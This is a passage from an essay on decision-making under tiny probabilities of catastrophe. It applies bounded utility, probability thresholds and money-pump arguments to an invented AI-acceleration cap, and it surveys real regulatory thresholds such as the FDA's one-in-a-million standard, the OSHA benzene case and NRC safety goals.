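If survival is worth 1,000 years of consumption, a society would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth 100 years, the same formula gives 33%. The cap reduces the risk by 1 in 12,500, for which the society would give up about 7% in the first case and 0.8% in the second. Since the cap costs about 1% of a year's output, it is worth its cost in the first case but not the second.

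Weitzman disliked this, calling cost-benefit analysis of climate change "distressingly dependent" on a number whose size nobody knows. He also warned against thinking that an arbitrary bound solves the problem. A bound removes the infinity, but the remaining value may still be huge, and it depends on a limit that nobody can justify. The same objection applies to K.

### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus says the theorem's assumptions are too strong. He imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks real societies would accept such a tiny risk if removing it were ruinously expensive. He suggests treating the loss of nearly all consumption as "extremely but not infinitely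 undesirable", which amounts to a limit on how bad an outcome counts.

He also argues that the theorem applies only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. To see how fat such tails are in practice, he looked at how often output per person collapsed in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Economic disasters were fairly common. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the cases, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. But the frequency of collapses dropped quickly enough as their size increased that the theorem would apply only if people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman assumed.

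That evidence is much less reassuring about extinction than about slumps, because it covers only recoverable disasters, in which every country still had survivors, neighbours and trading partners. For climate change, Nordhaus also argued that 400,000 years of ice-core data put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide could cause, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

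Another of his objections applies better here. The theorem covers how bad outcomes might get but doesn't include policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, their badness doesn't affect which policy to choose. In the invented case, a government could accept that the possible loss is unlimited and still refuse the cap if research would resume six months later at the same risk.

Nordhaus also offers a practical test for whether extreme events dominate a decision. Suppose a building code ignores earthquakes that happen less than once a century and requires houses to stand 100 metres from a fault. Officials then repeat the analysis, including rarer earthquakes each time. If the required distance soon stops changing much, they can rely on it. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, no best distance exists.

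Under expected value, the break-even risk reduction keeps shrinking as the assumed future gets larger. With the cap K set at a billion, it stays at about 1 in 43,000. That result is stable, but it follows from the government's choice of K.

Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", a real case in which extreme events completely dominate the analysis, though he listed "robotic enslavement" among the risks worth watching. Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his dismal theorem than about its form. In practice, both economists accepted a finite limit on how bad an outcome counts, but they disagreed about how reassuring that limit was. Weitzman's unease seems more justified for AI, where there is no physical limit and no record of past cases.

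### The price of a bound

Bounded scales have odd consequences of their own. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. It may imply that "better than" is not transitive. Or it may be timid, as a bounded scale is, which means that sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in the chance of winning.

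They illustrate the problem with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone offers to change the prize so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. That looks clearly better. In the next version, a winning ticket saves 100,000 people 99% of the time and 998 the other 1%. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Under a timid theory, this may be no better than the original raffle, in which case at least one of the apparent improvements must be rejected.

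Timidity about losses is harder to accept. If K is a billion, a government would rather face a 9.99% chance of losing 10^17 lives than a 10% chance of losing 10 billion. It would risk a catastrophe ten million times larger to lower the probability by 0.01 percentage points.

A bound on losses also makes a government seek risk once the outlook is terrible. With K still at a billion, the certain death of 3 billion people scores 0.9502. A gamble with a 95% chance of extinction and a 5% chance that nobody dies scores no more than 0.95, so the government would take the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible, and they doubt that additional suffering ever starts to matter less. The scale is also dangerous in practice, because a government that already expected a devastating war could use it to justify racing ahead with AI research in the hope of a miracle.

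Like Wilkinson, they also object to letting decisions depend on things nobody can affect. If wonderful events in distant galaxies have already brought the universe close to the best possible score, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty hardly raises it. The exponential scale used here avoids part of this problem. A disaster that is certain to happen whatever the government does shrinks the cap's cost and benefit in the same proportion, so the decision stays the same.

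The problem returns when the disaster and the catastrophe tend to occur together. Suppose AI would cause extinction only in the unlikely event that a world war had already killed 3 billion people. With K at a billion, the war's deaths count for 95% of the maximum badness, so preventing extinction afterwards counts for only 5% as much as it would without the war. The government pays for the cap even if there is no war. The break-even risk reduction rises from 1 in 43,000 to about 1 in 2,200, so the cap is no longer worth its cost. The government becomes less willing to protect humanity because the survivors would already have suffered so much.

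A defender of bounds can reply that a larger K confines most of these results to very large losses. If K is a trillion, the scale is almost linear for losses up to the present world population, and the strange preferences arise only with losses of hundreds of billions of lives or more. But a bound that loose allows the cap for a risk reduction of 1 in 43 million, so it restrains a government very little.

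### Why a bounded government can still chase tiny reductions in risk

All the break-even figures so far depend on measuring losses from a world in which humanity survives. A government could reasonably use another bounded scale, based on how many good lives people will live from now on. A future containing N good lives would score 1 − e^(−N/K), with K set at a billion. Extinction would score about 0, and a billion more years of humanity on Earth would score almost exactly 1.

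Under the cap, a sure benefit worth 23,000 lives adds practically nothing if humanity survives, because the future already scores so close to 1. The benefit matters only if extinction happens, because then those lives are nearly all there is. Extinction has a probability of 0.4%, so the sure benefit is worth 0.4% of 0.000023, the same as a reduction in extinction risk of about 1 in 11 million.

K and the limit on the scale are the same as before, but the break-even risk reduction is about 250 times smaller. It shrinks further as the baseline risk falls. If the baseline risk were one in a million, cutting it by 1 in 43 billion would be enough to outweigh the sure benefit. Tarsney uses this kind of case to argue that bounded utility doesn't remove fanaticism from the decisions people actually face. Bounded utility stops a tiny chance of a better world from outweighing an otherwise certain good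 outcome, but it can still give great weight to a tiny change in the probability of extinction.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a related case in which a utopia has a long and happy recorded history, but historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations faked the records to hide a terrible past. A government with a bounded scale may prefer a policy that helps a few people, but only if the records are fake, to one that helps everybody if they are genuine. This is because if the past was good, the world is already near the top of the scale, so helping everyone adds almost nothing.

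One solution is to make the scale completely flat above some level. Tarsney considers a version in which a trillion long, happy lives gets the highest possible score and anything better gets the same score. A sure benefit could then match any small chance of a much larger one, but only if the sure benefit were big enough to lift even the worst outcome to that level. Saving 23,000 people falls far short of this. Tarsney also finds the idea implausible because it gives no value to further improvements to a very good world.

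A regulator who wants a bound to restrain escalation therefore has to fix where the scale starts as well as where it levels off. With K at a million, the cap had to reduce the risk by 1 in 44 to pass when the government measured losses from a surviving world. When the government counts good lives from now on, a reduction of 1 in 11,000 is enough, and the cap only just fails because it reduces the risk by 1 in 12,500.

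## Can a government ignore probabilities below some line?

A government could use probability discounting instead of a bounded scale, which limits how much a loss can count. It would treat any probability below some line as zero and then maximise expected value using the remaining probabilities.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who proposed the St. Petersburg gamble. He thought that very unlikely cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they add a great deal to the expected winnings. She also collects three proposals for where the line should be:

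| Who proposed it | Line | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, eighteenth-century naturalist | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day |
| Condorcet, eighteenth-century mathematician | 1 in 144,768 | The gap between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 die within a day |
| Bradley Monton, contemporary philosopher | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The chance of some 50 tails in a row |

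Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who always maximize expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. He thinks everyone ought to ignore very small probabilities but may each choose their own line. The philosopher Nicholas Smith claims only that ignoring them is permissible, and he lets the line vary with the situation. His version might not apply to choices with finitely many possible outcomes, which would leave out almost all government decisions. Kosonen adds that a personal line seems less reasonable in ethics, where the question is which option is better, not which one someone prefers.

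Ignoring probabilities below some line gives the St. Petersburg gamble a finite value. The thirteenth prize has a 1 in 8,192 chance and the fourteenth a 1 in 16,384 chance, so someone who uses Buffon's line counts only the first thirteen prizes and values the gamble at about $13. With Monton's line, it is worth about $50.

Under Monton's line, Bostrom's Pascal can also ignore his probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. Balfour's drinker still has to buy the pint, because his probability of 1 in a quadrillion is just above the line.

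### Four ways to ignore a small probability

The advice to ignore small probabilities is incomplete as a rule, because a decision involves many probabilities. Suppose an official uses Buffon's line to decide about a dam.

The simplest method is to ignore unlikely outcomes. If the dam has a 1 in 20,000 chance of collapsing this year, the official treats it as safe and concludes that no repair is worth any money.

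Another method is to ignore unlikely states, where a state is something the official can't control, such as a flood. Suppose the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing, and a repair would save it only in a moderate flood, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance. An official who ignores unlikely states leaves out the moderate flood and so sees no benefit in the repair. An official who ignores only unlikely outcomes still values the repair, because a collapse is likely enough to count with or without the repair.

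Trimming the tails means ranking all possible outcomes from worst to best, then ignoring the worst and best outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 in 10,000 at each end. Suppose the dam could fail in ten ways, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance and a different death toll. Someone who ignores every outcome less likely than 1 in 10,000 would ignore all ten. Trimming removes only the two deadliest, whose probabilities add up to 1 in 10,000.

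The official could also ignore small differences between options. For example, one design for a new dam might fail only in a severe flood, which has a 0.1% chance, and another only in an earthquake, which has a 0.095% chance. Neither event is unlikely enough to ignore, so under the other three methods the official would pay something extra for the second design. An official who ignores small differences would buy the cheaper design, because their chances of failure differ by only 1 in 20,000.

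Tarsney describes a precise version of this last method, which he calls quantile discounting. The official lists each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the two lists rank by rank. If the first option is better only over a stretch of ranks whose total probability is below the line, and the second is better over a wide stretch, the official chooses the second.

### Buffon's line and the six-month cap

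In the invented case, the chance of extinction is 0.4% without the cap and 0.392% with it. Buffon's line is 0.01%.

| What the government ignores | What it compares with the line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely outcomes | Extinction: 0.4% or 0.392% | Both count, so it imposes the cap |
| Tails | Extinction after trimming: 0.39% or 0.382% | Both count, so it imposes the cap |
| Unlikely states | Worlds that only the cap would save: 1 in 12,500 | It ignores them and refuses the cap |
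| Small differences | The gap between the options: 1 in 12,500 | It ignores the gap and refuses the cap |

The government agrees with itself about every fact and reaches opposite verdicts, depending on whether it tests the baseline risk or the risk reduction.

Buffon based his threshold on a man's total risk of dying today, while Condorcet based his on a difference between two risks, presumably because men of 47 don't worry noticeably more about dying today than men of 37 do. If the government compares like with like, the baseline risk is 40 times Buffon's threshold and the risk reduction is almost 12 times Condorcet's, so the cap counts on both tests. The government can dismiss the cap only by comparing the risk reduction with Buffon's threshold, which he based on a total risk.

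Men of 56 also live longer than they did in Buffon's day. An American man of that age now has roughly a 1% chance of dying within the year, or about 1 in 36,500 per day. A government that repeated Buffon's reasoning with the daily figure would take the cap's 1 in 12,500 into account under every method in the table.

Trimming the tails has a more serious weakness. Suppose a stranger threatens to end humanity unless the government pays him five dollars, and the government thinks the threat has a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being real. Extinction already has a 0.4% chance, so trimming doesn't remove the tiny probability that the stranger adds. With 10^17 future lives at stake, paying saves 100 lives in expectation, so the government pays. Kosonen points out that, in general, trimming offers no protection from a mugger if the outcome he threatens is already likely enough for some unrelated reason.

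She also describes versions that trim the changes an option makes to the status quo. A government using one of those would refuse the stranger, but with Buffon's line it would also ignore the cap. To refuse the stranger and still consider the cap, it would need a much lower line, perhaps 1 in a billion.

### When one event becomes many

Anyone who ignores unlikely outcomes has to decide what counts as one outcome. Extinction in March 2030 and extinction in April 2030 are different outcomes. If the 0.4% is spread evenly over ten years, each month has a chance of about 1 in 30,000, which is below Buffon's line. The government can then ignore all 120 months, and therefore the whole 0.4% risk.

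Kosonen considers a natural fix, which is to count two outcomes as different only if somebody would prefer one to the other. That stops people from splitting an event by irrelevant details, such as the weather on the day, but it doesn't help with extinction. Most people would prefer a later date to an earlier one, so extinction on different dates would still count as different outcomes. Her example is a perfectly sharp dart thrown at a board where every point has a slightly different value. The dart has zero probability of hitting any particular point, so the thrower would have to ignore every possible result, however low the line is set.

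Unlikely states of the world raise the same difficulty. If five laboratories are equally likely to cause the catastrophe that the cap would prevent, the 1 in 12,500 chance becomes five chances of 1 in 62,500. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities has a "hefty cost" for rational choice, partly because so much depends on how the possibilities are divided. In a regulatory dispute, each side's lawyers would choose their own way of dividing them.

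Trimming the tails avoids this problem. The 120 versions of extinction are next to one another at the bottom of the ranking, and their probabilities add up to 0.4% however finely anyone divides them.

### Choosing the worse option

A government that ignores a 1 in 20,000 risk has no reason to accept a safeguard against it, even a free one. This violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it never turns out worse and might turn out better. Yoaav Isaacs and other philosophers have raised this objection.

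Kosonen shows that using the ignored probabilities as tiebreakers isn't enough, although it would lead the government to accept the free safeguard. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the government ignores probabilities below 3%. One ticket pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50 and $100 on number 51. A second ticket is the same except that it pays $100 on number 50, so it never pays less than the first.

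The $100 prize has a 1% chance with the first ticket and a 2% chance with the second, so a person who ignores unlikely outcomes leaves it out of both calculations. The first ticket then has 50 winning numbers out of 99, for an expected value of $5.05, and the second has 49 out of 98, for an expected value of $5.00. Because these values are not tied, the person picks the first ticket, which is the worse one.

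Monton responds by adding dominance as a separate rule. A government could throw out every option that is plainly worse than another and apply its line only to the rest. Kosonen thinks this looks ad hoc, though she allows that some people will accept this drawback. Trimming the tails doesn't need the extra rule here, since it makes the tickets equal and the tiebreaker then favours the better one.

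Ignoring unlikely states leads to stranger results when there are three options. Take the same machine with a line of 2%, so that a 2% chance counts and a 1% chance doesn't:

- Option A pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Option B pays $10 on every number.
- Option C pays $1,000 on number 1, and $1 on every other number.

A beats B because its 2% chance of $1,000 is worth $20. B beats C because C's 1% chance of $1,000 is ignored, which leaves B's $10 against C's $1. C beats A because they differ only on number 2, a 1% chance that is ignored, and on numbers 3 to 100, where C pays $1 more.

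If the person compares all three options at once, they ignore all the small chances and choose B. Removing C makes them choose A instead, even though nobody wanted C. An official who disliked one of two policies could defeat it by adding a third that nobody intends to adopt.

### Paying to lose a shutdown switch

Trimming the tails passes these tests, but Kosonen presents a money pump against it. It works because making a danger depend on a rare trigger can push its probability below the line.

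Her example uses money, but a similar one can be built for AI policy. Suppose there is a 1 in 8,000 chance that AI systems escape control next year. If they do, humanity has a 50% chance of extinction unless the government shuts down every laboratory. A shutdown is extremely expensive but removes the danger. The government trims its tails at 1 in 10,000.

Before anything happens, the government compares two plans. If it never shuts the laboratories down, the chance of extinction is 1 in 16,000, and trimming removes all of it. If it plans to shut them down when systems escape, it has a 1 in 8,000 chance of paying for the shutdown, and trimming removes only part of that chance. So the government prefers the plan without a shutdown.

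The government also knows that it would change its mind after an escape, because extinction would then have a 50% chance. To prevent that, it will pay now to have the shutdown switch destroyed. It could have kept both the switch and the money and not used the switch, so paying leaves it worse off whatever happens.

The government could avoid the payment by sticking to its original plan. But then it would accept an even chance of extinction because it had once judged that chance too remote to matter. Kosonen says no reasonable view recommends such a choice in her own version of the case. Her objection applies even if nobody exploits the government, since wanting to destroy the switch is bad enough.

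A sharp line also makes some tiny improvements far too valuable. Suppose the government ignores small differences, counts only living Americans, and is considering a version of the $300 billion cap that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,001. That is just below Buffon's line, so it counts the benefit as zero. If a change to the cap raised the reduction to exactly 1 in 10,000, the benefit would jump to $442 billion. Under this rule, the government should be willing to pay up to $142 billion for the change, which lowers the risk by another 1 in 100 million and would be worth about $44 million without the line.

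### Why ignoring small differences leads in a circle

Ignoring small differences is the most reliable way to refuse the cap, because the baseline risk doesn't affect the verdict and nobody can change it by redescribing events. It is also the method that Tarsney's proof rules out. The three-world table earlier was a miniature version of the proof, and the full version works for any line. With Buffon's, it runs as follows:

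1. Divide the possibilities into 12,500 equally likely worlds, so that the probability of each one is below the line.
2. Offer the government a deal in which every world gains $1 billion and one world also loses $12.5 trillion, roughly five months of US output. The loss has a 1 in 12,500 chance, so the government ignores it and accepts.
3. Repeat the offer, moving the loss to a different world each time, until it has fallen on every world once.
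4. Every world has now gained $12.5 trillion and lost $12.5 trillion. The government is exactly where it began, although it judged every deal to be an improvement.

To avoid this, the government would have to reject one of three assumptions: that its preferences don't run in a circle, that a guaranteed better outcome beats a guaranteed worse one, or that any outcome could be at least slightly better. Tarsney thinks accepting circular preferences is the least bad of the three options, though he rejects it too.

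A circle with enough steps would do no harm in practice. But a line high enough to exclude the cap produces a circle of only about 12,500 steps, and a large government makes thousands of decisions a year, so it could go a good part of the way round within a decade even without a mugger leading it. Lowering the line enough to make the circle harmless would also let the cap back in.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the line move with the context doesn't help. Both problems appear in the invented case, where trimming the tails makes the government pay the stranger and ignoring small differences gives it circular preferences.

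### A hundred small warnings

The objection most likely to matter in practice needs no exotic gambles. Suppose a government receives 100 independent warnings, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Every one is below Buffon's line, so the government ignores them all. The chance that at least one comes true is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100 ≈ 0.5%

That is more than the 0.4% baseline risk that made the cap worth considering. If the government counts only living Americans, removing any one of these risks is worth $221 billion, and removing all of them about $22 trillion. A government that ignores probabilities below the line would pay nothing to remove any of them.

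The combined risk depends on how the warnings are related. If all 100 rest on the same question, such as whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration, they might all come true together or not at all, and the combined risk could be as low as 1 in 20,000. Warnings about AI probably overlap a good deal, so the real figure would be somewhere between that and about 1 in 200. A government that had dismissed each warning as negligible would have no reason to estimate it.

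A company could also deliberately split one risk into smaller ones that fall below the line. If a research programme carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the company could divide it into 20 stages and apply for approval of each one. Each stage would carry a chance of about 1 in 20,000, and a regulator using Buffon's line would approve all of them.

Risks also add up across people. The safety rule described earlier lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If the government applied Buffon's line to each person separately, it would count no benefit to anyone and reject the rule, and ten people would die. A government therefore has to apply any line to society as a whole. The rule then passes easily, because it is almost certain to save somebody.

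### Applying the line to a whole policy

Isaacs raised a related problem about choices made one after another, and Smith and Monton both replied that a person should judge similar choices together. On that view, the government should decide whether to ignore all warnings of this kind, not just this one, and it shouldn't ignore them because that would leave a 0.5% chance of disaster. The company with 20 stages fails for the same reason, because the regulator looks at the stages' combined risk of 0.1%.

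Applying the line to whole policies instead of single events handles the simplest cases, but someone still has to decide which choices count as one policy. One country's cap lowers the risk by 1 in 12,500, which is below Buffon's line of 1 in 10,000. If five countries impose similar caps as a joint policy, and each cap has the same effect, the reduction is 1 in 2,500 and counts in full. If one country writes a separate order for each of its five laboratories, every order falls far below the line. The caps have the same effects however officials group them, but the grouping determines whether those effects count, as it did with events.

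Grouping also lets weak claims pass the line when they are combined with stronger ones. Suppose the government adds the stranger's threat, at 1 in a quadrillion, to the 100 warnings. The group is still well above the line. If every member of a group above the line counts in full, the government has to take the stranger's threat seriously, and the line no longer excludes any claim that resembles a credible one. If the government tests each member separately before adding it, it ignores the 100 warnings again.

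The problem is worse because warnings arrive over years. Suppose 99 have passed without a disaster. The hundredth still carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of one, and the others no longer carry any. A government that applied the line afresh would ignore the hundredth. To act on it, the government has to follow a policy it adopted when it faced all 100, even though the reason for that policy has mostly expired. That is much easier to defend than accepting an even chance of extinction, since the government only has to keep taking precautions, but it means that the policy, rather than the line, determines how the government responds.

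Kosonen points out that judging similar choices together doesn't stop her money pump either. The shutdown switch involves a single rare event, so there are no similar choices to group with it.

A stricter version of the reply would limit the total probability that the government ignores. It could ignore at most 1 in 10,000 over a decade, across all warnings, and keep a running total. If it expected 100 warnings and divided the limit equally among them, it could ignore each one only if its probability was below about 1 in a million. The combined risk from ignored warnings could then never exceed the original line, whether or not the warnings were independent.

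The account would still need rules about which warnings to ignore first, since two warnings of 1 in 20,000 would use up the whole allowance. Refusing the cap, which would reduce risk by 1 in 12,500, would use 80% of the allowance and leave 1 in 50,000 for every other warning the government wanted to ignore for the rest of the decade.

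## How do safety regulators already treat very small risks?

Safety regulators were drawing lines under small risks long before anyone issued an AI acceleration warning. A de minimis threshold, a level of risk below which a regulator takes no action, gets its name from the Latin maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. Regulators also set limits from above, which mark a risk as too high to accept. The best-known numbers of both kinds come in different units:

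| Who set it, and for what | Number | Unit | Legal fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cancer-causing dyes | 1 in 1 million | One person, over a lifetime | A court rejected it in 1987 |
| US Supreme Court opinion, workplace chemicals | 1 in 1,000 | One worker, with regular exposure | An example, which the workplace regulator adopted as a benchmark |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 | One reactor, per year | A benchmark, not a licensing requirement |
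| NRC, radiation "below regulatory concern" | About 1 in 200,000 | One person, per year | Congress cancelled it in 1992 |
| Aviation regulators, failures that destroy an aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | One type of failure, per flight hour | Guidance on a binding rule |
| UK Health and Safety Executive, risk to the public | Intolerable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | One person, per year | Guidance |
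| UK Health and Safety Executive, accidents that kill 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | One industrial site, per year | Guidance |
| Dutch government, accidents that kill N or more | 1 in 1,000, divided by N² | One industrial site, per year | A guide value that officials may exceed if they give reasons |
| Asteroid observers | 1% | One asteroid's chance of hitting Earth | A voluntary agreement to issue a warning |

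Risk figures need to cover the same period before they can be compared. The NRC's 1 in 200,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 2,900 over 70 years, which is 350 times the FDA's figure.

### One in a million

The one-in-a-million threshold grew out of a ban that had no lower limit. In 1958 Congress added the Delaney Clause to food law, barring any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. It extended the clause to colour additives in 1960. In 1962 Congress made an exception for livestock drugs such as the hormone DES, provided they left no detectable residue in meat, according to a Justice Department legal opinion. The FDA then had to decide how small a residue a test must be able to detect. It first proposed a residue that carried a 1 in 100 million lifetime risk of cancer, and in 1977 it settled on 1 in a million.

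In 1986 the FDA tried to apply the same line to dyes. Government scientists had estimated that two dyes used in cosmetics carried lifetime cancer risks of at most 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion, and the agency approved both. The campaign group Public Citizen sued and won in the D.C. Circuit in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987).

The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of a mould toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, and so does spending 1,000 minutes a year in high-altitude Denver instead of Washington. The judges also recognized that the ban could backfire, since a company that can't use a dye with a 1 in 20 million cancer risk might switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other harm. But Congress had considered letting officials tolerate tiny doses and had refused, partly because lawmakers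 thought dyes had little value. The court concluded "with some reluctance" that the FDA had no power to make an exception and should ask Congress for one. The cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government opposed the request in the Justice Department's *Brief For The Federal Respondents In Opposition* (1988), and the Court declined.

The ruling restricts who may set a threshold for small risks, and Congress has since set one itself. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 use a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk to decide when the Environmental Protection Agency must consider tighter limits on an industry's emissions. An AI law that forbade any risk of extinction would leave a regulator, like the FDA, with no authority to ignore even the least plausible claim.

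The D.C. Circuit also considered whether many small risks might add up to a large one. A person would need exposure to more than 2,000 chemicals, each posing a risk exactly at the line, to reach a hundredth of the average male smoker's risk. This reassurance about dyes does not extend to extinction, because in the invented case the risks from 100 independent warnings, each below Buffon's line, added up to more than the baseline risk.

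### The benzene case

Benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had little direct evidence about doses as low as 10. Its policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

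The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, with no majority opinion. Four of the five concluded that a safe workplace isn't a risk-free one, so OSHA must first find that workers face a "significant risk" that a rule could lessen. The fifth, William Rehnquist, thought Congress had delegated too much of its lawmaking power to the agency.

John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, illustrated the idea by saying that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapours might well be. Only three justices signed that passage, and Stevens added that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA has nevertheless used one in a thousand over a working life as its benchmark ever since.

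Stevens's examples are a factor of a million apart, and the disputed risk lay between them. An industry witness had testified that exposure at the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is a risk of at most 1 in 2,000 per worker, half the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on.

His main worry was how much power OSHA would have. Thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens. If OSHA needed only an expert's opinion that a substance carried some risk, however small, to justify a rule, it could impose enormous costs for little or no benefit.

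The requirement also delayed protection for workers. OSHA went back to the evidence and estimated that exposure to benzene at 10 parts per million over a working life would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, against 10 at 1 part per million. In 1987 it issued the same limit of 1 part per million that the Court had rejected, after workers had spent nine more years under the old limit of 10.

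The significant-risk test applies to the baseline risk, not to how much of that risk a rule removes or at what cost. Justice Lewis Powell would also have required a rule's costs to bear a reasonable relation to its benefits, but in 1981 the Court ruled that the workplace law does not require a cost-benefit test.

An existential catastrophe poses the same risk to each person as to the whole society, so the invented case's baseline of 0.4% is 4 in 1,000 per person, four times the risk in Stevens's example. But Stevens and two colleagues also wanted OSHA to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. In the invented case, there is a 90% chance that the warning is false and the risk is zero, and a 10% chance that the risk is 4%. An official who averages the two finds a significant risk, but one who asks whether a significant risk probably exists does not. Stevens did not have to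 choose between these readings because everyone agreed that the chemical he was writing about could kill.

### Nuclear safety goals

The NRC started writing numerical safety goals after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency's history of the effort, describes an early proposal made by its advisory committee in 1980. For each kind of risk, the committee wanted two numbers, a limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal to aim for. It also wanted to count deaths in large accidents more heavily, with a coefficient of 1.2. If that coefficient is used as an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths.

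The commission left this weighting out of its final goals in 1986. Instead, it said a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. At the accident and cancer rates of the time, those limits were about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. The commission chose 0.1% so that people living beside a plant would have no special reason to worry about it.

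In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year. For about 95 reactors, that allows roughly one damaged core a century. But the commission decided that the risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, even though a sample of plants had comfortably met its safety goals. NRC staff wrote in 2000 that the policy statement "was not a regulation", although it influenced which safety upgrades the agency could order at existing plants.

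The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once tried to set a radiation dose below which it would not regulate. Its 1990 "below regulatory concern" policy would have exempted some waste and consumer products that exposed each person to no more than 10 millirem a year, about a thirtieth of natural background radiation. Critics objected that it would expose people to radiation without their knowledge or consent. The commission suspended the policy in 1991, and Congress cancelled it the next year.

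In 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider fixed limits for radiation. The agency replied in July 2026 that science doesn't support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The NRC kept its model in which every dose adds some risk, but proposed dropping a 50-year-old rule that requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already under the limit.

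In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compared the old rule to telling drivers on a 55-mile-an-hour road to go as slowly as is reasonable. The NRC's plan to drop the rule could take effect early in 2027. It would leave the limits on total dose unchanged, including 100 millirem a year for the public, but WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) quotes critics who fear that doses will creep up towards those limits. The NRC has not identified a safe dose despite decades of research on exposed people and animals, so we should not expect a government to find a safe level of AI acceleration by asking experts.

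### Limits that tighten as the death toll rises

British regulators sort risks into three bands. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive says a hazard should expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000, and it treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. The National Academies explain that US law also accepts higher risks at work, on the theory that employees get wages in return.

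These limits apply to each person's risk separately, so they are too weak for a catastrophe that kills everyone at once. A 1 in a million yearly risk of extinction would fall in the broadly acceptable band, but it means 340 expected American deaths a year. At $13 million per death, eliminating that risk would be worth $4.4 billion a year.

Several governments set stricter limits on the probability of accidents that would kill more people. Britain considers a site's risk intolerable if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 50 or more people. That figure came from judgements about the oil and gas sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. The Dutch limit tightens much faster as the number of deaths rises. It allows a site a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing 10 or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more.

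Neither the British nor the Dutch government meant its limit to apply to human extinction. British regulators set a limit for only one number of deaths, so extending it to larger disasters requires choosing how fast the allowed probability should fall as deaths rise. The table shows two versions, one in which the probability falls in proportion to deaths and one that uses the exponent of 1.2 proposed by the NRC's advisers, and compares both with the Dutch formula.

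| Rule | 50 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK point, in proportion to deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 billion |
| UK point, with an exponent of 1.2 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 35 trillion |
| Dutch formula | 1 in 2.5 million a year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 64 sextillion (about 10^-23) |

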